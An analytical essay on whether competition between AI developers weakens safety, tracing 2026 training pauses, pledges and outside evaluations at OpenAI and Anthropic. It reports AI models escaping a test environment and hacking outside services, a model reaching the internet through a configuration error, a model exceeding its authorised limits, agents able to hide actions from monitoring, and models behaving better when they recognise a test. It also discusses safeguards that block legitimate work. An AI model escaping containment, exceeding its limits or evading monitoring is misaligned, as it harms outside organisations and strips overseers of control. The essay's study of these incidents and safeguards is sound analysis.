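OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause. The first is that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. The second is that OpenAI then found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

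The table lists the main slowdowns by the date each became public. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

| Made public | Company | What it held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, products |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs, products |
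| 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Other training, products |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and their use inside the company | 11 days | Products, including new models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Work on later models |
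| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and the general release of some advanced models | At least six weeks for the pretraining | Smaller research projects, products |

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI kept launching products. Its website lists the releases of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. OpenAI also held its developer conference on 29 September and made more than 20 major announcements, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

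Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A pause in training is stronger evidence against the simple theory than a withheld release. A company that withholds a model loses sales, but it can still use the model to build the next one, so it doesn't have to fall behind. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

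Anthropic's delay is therefore the hardest case for the theory. The company has postponed pretraining and is moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. However, only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started pretraining. A company that was late for ordinary reasons could call the delay caution, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference from the dates.

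### Promises, and what became of them

Employees had asked for a slower pace before their companies did. Staff at several developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter that called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. A copy of the signatures that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub on 28 July lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously.

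The letter is evidence of what many employees want, but it required no sacrifice from their employers. According to Gizmodo, Musk signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause on powerful new models, then launched a company to compete with OpenAI a few months later.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asked developers to admit outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

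On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit report that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force.

Anthropic has at least partly kept its pledge. Six researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. If he is right, competition may have weakened the pledge, since a company without rivals would have less reason to guard its secrets.

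METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

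It's hard to tell whether rivals took advantage of the pauses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). These releases can't have been responses to Anthropic's delay, which it announced on 30 November. OpenAI's new Astra matched Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind because of its two pauses and its shelved release.

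### The race to the top

Believers in a race to the top would expect some of this restraint. Amodei says Anthropic's founders hoped to make the whole industry safer by being both careful and successful. Other companies could adopt the safety methods Anthropic published. Good practices would attract talented people, and rivals would copy those practices to compete for them. Published risk analyses would help the public hold every developer to account.

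His best example comes from hiring. When someone accepts a job because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. The strategy works best for a company in the lead, but he admits that being in the lead also speeds up the race.

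A researcher could test the hiring story by listing the practices that recruits cited, noting when each recruit turned down a rival, and checking whether that rival adopted the practice sooner than companies that lost no recruits. The researcher would need to treat the recruits' stated reasons with caution, though. Mowshowitz points out that people who want to work at Anthropic may cite its safety practices to show that they would fit in, which may give other companies a false impression of how much the practices matter to recruits.

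Altman's pledge on evaluators is the clearest public example of one company matching another. It came too soon after Amodei's essay to have been a response to lost recruits, but OpenAI may have worried about looking less careful than its rival. The pledge also placed a similar burden on both companies, so their relative positions stayed much the same. But no rival appears to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay by 3 December. If rivals copy only the easy steps, the race to the top may raise some standards without reducing the pressure to build quickly.

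Anthropic's response to OpenAI's August pause is harder to classify. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Within two weeks, it announced a partial pause of its own. It may have been matching its rival, but it had also disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Those incidents would have given it a reason to pause even if OpenAI had not paused.

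### Has competition made models better aligned?

Rinehart claims more broadly that competition to release new models has driven companies to align them better. His evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor. An AI agent tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour from a model in realistic conversations, and another model scores the results. Scores for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved markedly during 2025.

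The scores show that these companies' models improved on the test, but not that competition caused the improvement. In the example at the start, Alder's safety effort also rose, even though competition kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. Rinehart also treats xAI as an exception, which competes with the same companies but didn't make the same progress. Someone could reply that xAI's customers want something different from a chatbot, but that explanation would have been more convincing if it had been offered before the scores came out.

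Developers have also used Petri's scores as a target, which may make the scores improve faster than the models do. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier model Sol. But OpenAI warns that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

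Rinehart published his essay in April, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. These incidents don't refute him, since models can become better behaved and still do more damage as they become more capable. He had also said that the improvement might not continue in more capable models. His argument relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's theory that societies become safer mainly by making and correcting mistakes. Competition can speed up this learning when customers complain about the mistakes, but it helps less with failures that customers never see or that nobody can correct.

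### Safety that customers want

Whether competition helps depends on which kind of safety customers are buying. The table separates four kinds.

| Safety work | What customers notice | What the companies did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI agents to stay within set limits | Fewer unwanted actions | Astra never went after forbidden targets in a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time |
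| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Interruptions to some legitimate work | Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for such help, up from 59% for Sol |
| Monitoring models used inside the company | Nothing | Companies ran some tests without their usual protections, and OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring after July |
| Delaying the next model | A later upgrade | Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks |

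Businesses that let an AI agent work on their files have reason to want one that stays within its limits, so competition for customers could explain much of Astra's improvement here. Rinehart's claim is most plausible for this kind of safety.

Customers have mixed feelings about refusals. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and said they would sometimes block legitimate work. It accepted this to protect potential victims of attacks, most of whom aren't its customers. Anthropic, by contrast, advertised that Claude Fable 5.2 triggered about 55 per cent fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than the previous version.

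That figure doesn't show whether Anthropic relaxed its safeguards. A filter that used to block 20 of every 1,000 legitimate requests would now block 9, but the company could have achieved this by getting better at telling researchers from attackers or by letting more of both through. To find out which, we would need to know what share of harmful requests the old and new filters stopped. Anthropic also sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to organisations it has verified. Some customers evidently want less protection, often for good reasons such as finding flaws in their own software.

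Customers can't see a company's internal monitoring, so the race theory predicts that companies will neglect it. The record before July fits this prediction fairly well. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring the company uses on public versions when they hacked the three organisations. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Companies can have a good reason to do this, because they can't measure how well a model performs dangerous tasks if it refuses them. But a company can switch off refusals and still monitor the model.

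OpenAI's later conduct fits the prediction less well. It now monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools and has cut its training clusters off from the internet, although few customers would notice if it did neither. Fear of another attack explains these changes better than customer demand does, since Hugging Face could trace the damage and outsiders could hold OpenAI responsible.

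### What a race theorist could reply

A race theorist has several ways to explain the restraint of 2026. Some of them follow from the theory, while others only protect it.

One reply is that the incidents made hurrying less rewarding. In North and South's game, a system built in a hurry fails 30 per cent of the time. Suppose an accident convinces both companies that the true figure is 50 per cent. A company that hurries against a careful rival then earns 40 instead of 56, while being careful too would earn it 50. If both hurry, each earns 25, still more than the 20 that a careful company earns against a rival that hurries. Each company now does best by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to be careful.

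So restraint after an accident follows from the theory without any new assumption. The game already included a company's own losses, and an accident changes only the company's estimate of the risk. OpenAI's pauses fit this account, because both came after its own incidents. But a company that ignored its rivals would also pause after an accident and resume when it had fixed the problem. The pauses refute the claim that companies never slow down alone, but they do little to show whether competition matters.

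The same reply fails for Anthropic's delay, which Amodei said was a precaution and not a response to any incident. A defender of the theory could answer that the attack on Hugging Face had frightened Anthropic too, and Amodei did urge every developer to act as if the incident had been its own. But if an accident at another company four months earlier is enough to explain the delay, defenders could find an accident to explain almost any act of restraint, and the explanation would only protect the theory from counterevidence.

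Another reply is that the pauses were too short to matter. In 2026, the best model typically kept its lead for about seven weeks. OpenAI's pauses of 14 and 11 days were 29 and 22 per cent of that, while Anthropic's six weeks would be 86 per cent. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a site critical of Amodei's plan, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

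The reply would follow from the theory if the theorist had named a limit beforehand. Without one, anyone can call a pause short once it has ended. If the theorist had predicted, for example, that no company would pause for more than half of the usual lead, OpenAI's pauses would have fit the prediction, but Anthropic's would have seemed to contradict it. The prediction might still have held, because a late start to pretraining needn't delay the finished model by as much if Anthropic uses more computing power to catch up.

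A third possibility is that companies asked for joint limits because none would stop for long alone. The theory predicts this, since it holds that competitors in a trap prefer a rule that binds them all. Anthropic's own waiting period, for example, is 14 days, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. If Amodei thinks safety requires 60 to 90 days, Anthropic is doing between a sixth and a quarter of that alone.

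That comparison is inexact because the legal wait would cover only models that are much more capable than earlier ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, while Anthropic's rule covers any new model that advances the frontier. Amodei also describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic may have started with a short wait to see how well it works.

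Another possible explanation for Amodei's request is commercial self-interest. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A leading company may like a rule that slows everyone because it keeps the others behind. Amodei's argument that coordination would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" fits either explanation.

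Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant developer and country. If Amodei said yes, competition would be the reason Anthropic doesn't stop. If he said no, Anthropic would not be trapped into continuing, though competition could still trap it into moving faster than it wants. Mowshowitz suspects the answer is no, because Amodei has other objections to a pause besides the fear that authoritarian states would get ahead.

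Finally, a defender of the theory could dismiss the restraint as publicity. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of Amodei's September essay. If the aim was to sell shares, Anthropic's interest in restraint should have faded after the IPO. Instead, the company announced its longest delay on 30 November, soon after going public.

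Investors seem to have liked the news. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent that morning. If a six-week delay seriously reduced a developer's chance of winning a huge prize, we would expect its shares to fall. But Amodei announced his proposals for a law at the same time, and investors may have hoped that the law would slow Anthropic's rivals or reduce the risk of a disaster, so we can't tell from one morning's share price what they thought of the delay itself.

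The rise lets the theorist argue that caution pleases investors and so isn't a sacrifice, while the theory concerns only safety effort that puts a company at a disadvantage. That argument is fair if the theorist says beforehand which precautions investors will reward. If the theorist can explain any precaution afterwards as good for business, no precaution can count against the theory.

### What January could show

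Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January, but Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei's promise to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety. The length of the delay could help distinguish between the theories, especially if a rival has pulled ahead by then. If competition drives Anthropic's decisions, a rival's success should make it start sooner or settle for less progress on safety. Otherwise, the start should depend only on how the safety work is going.

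Suppose a race theorist gives Anthropic an 80 per cent chance of starting by the end of January if a rival has pulled ahead, and someone who thinks rivals don't matter gives it 60 per cent. If a rival has pulled ahead, a start by then would multiply the odds that the race theory is right by 1.33, and a further delay would halve them. The delay would count against the theory more than the start would count for it.

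The result would be stronger evidence if Anthropic wrote down, before January, what the safety work has to achieve. METR's researchers inside the company could then record whether it had met those standards when it started. Without such a record, a start in January could mean either that the company had finished the work or that it was no longer willing to wait.

The 14-day wait could provide more evidence than the delay, because it applies each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. Researchers could compare how often the company shortens the wait or makes an exception after a rival's launch and at other times. Safety research is already exempt, so they would also have to check whether staff had started labeling ordinary development as safety work.

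Another pause by OpenAI could be informative too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. If OpenAI applies this rule to itself, the documents should give a reason for each restart that doesn't depend on rivals. The September pause shows why dates alone aren't enough to explain a restart. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and OpenAI resumed training the next day. That looks like a response to a rival, but OpenAI says it had spent the pause finding and fixing security flaws, work it could hardly have done overnight.
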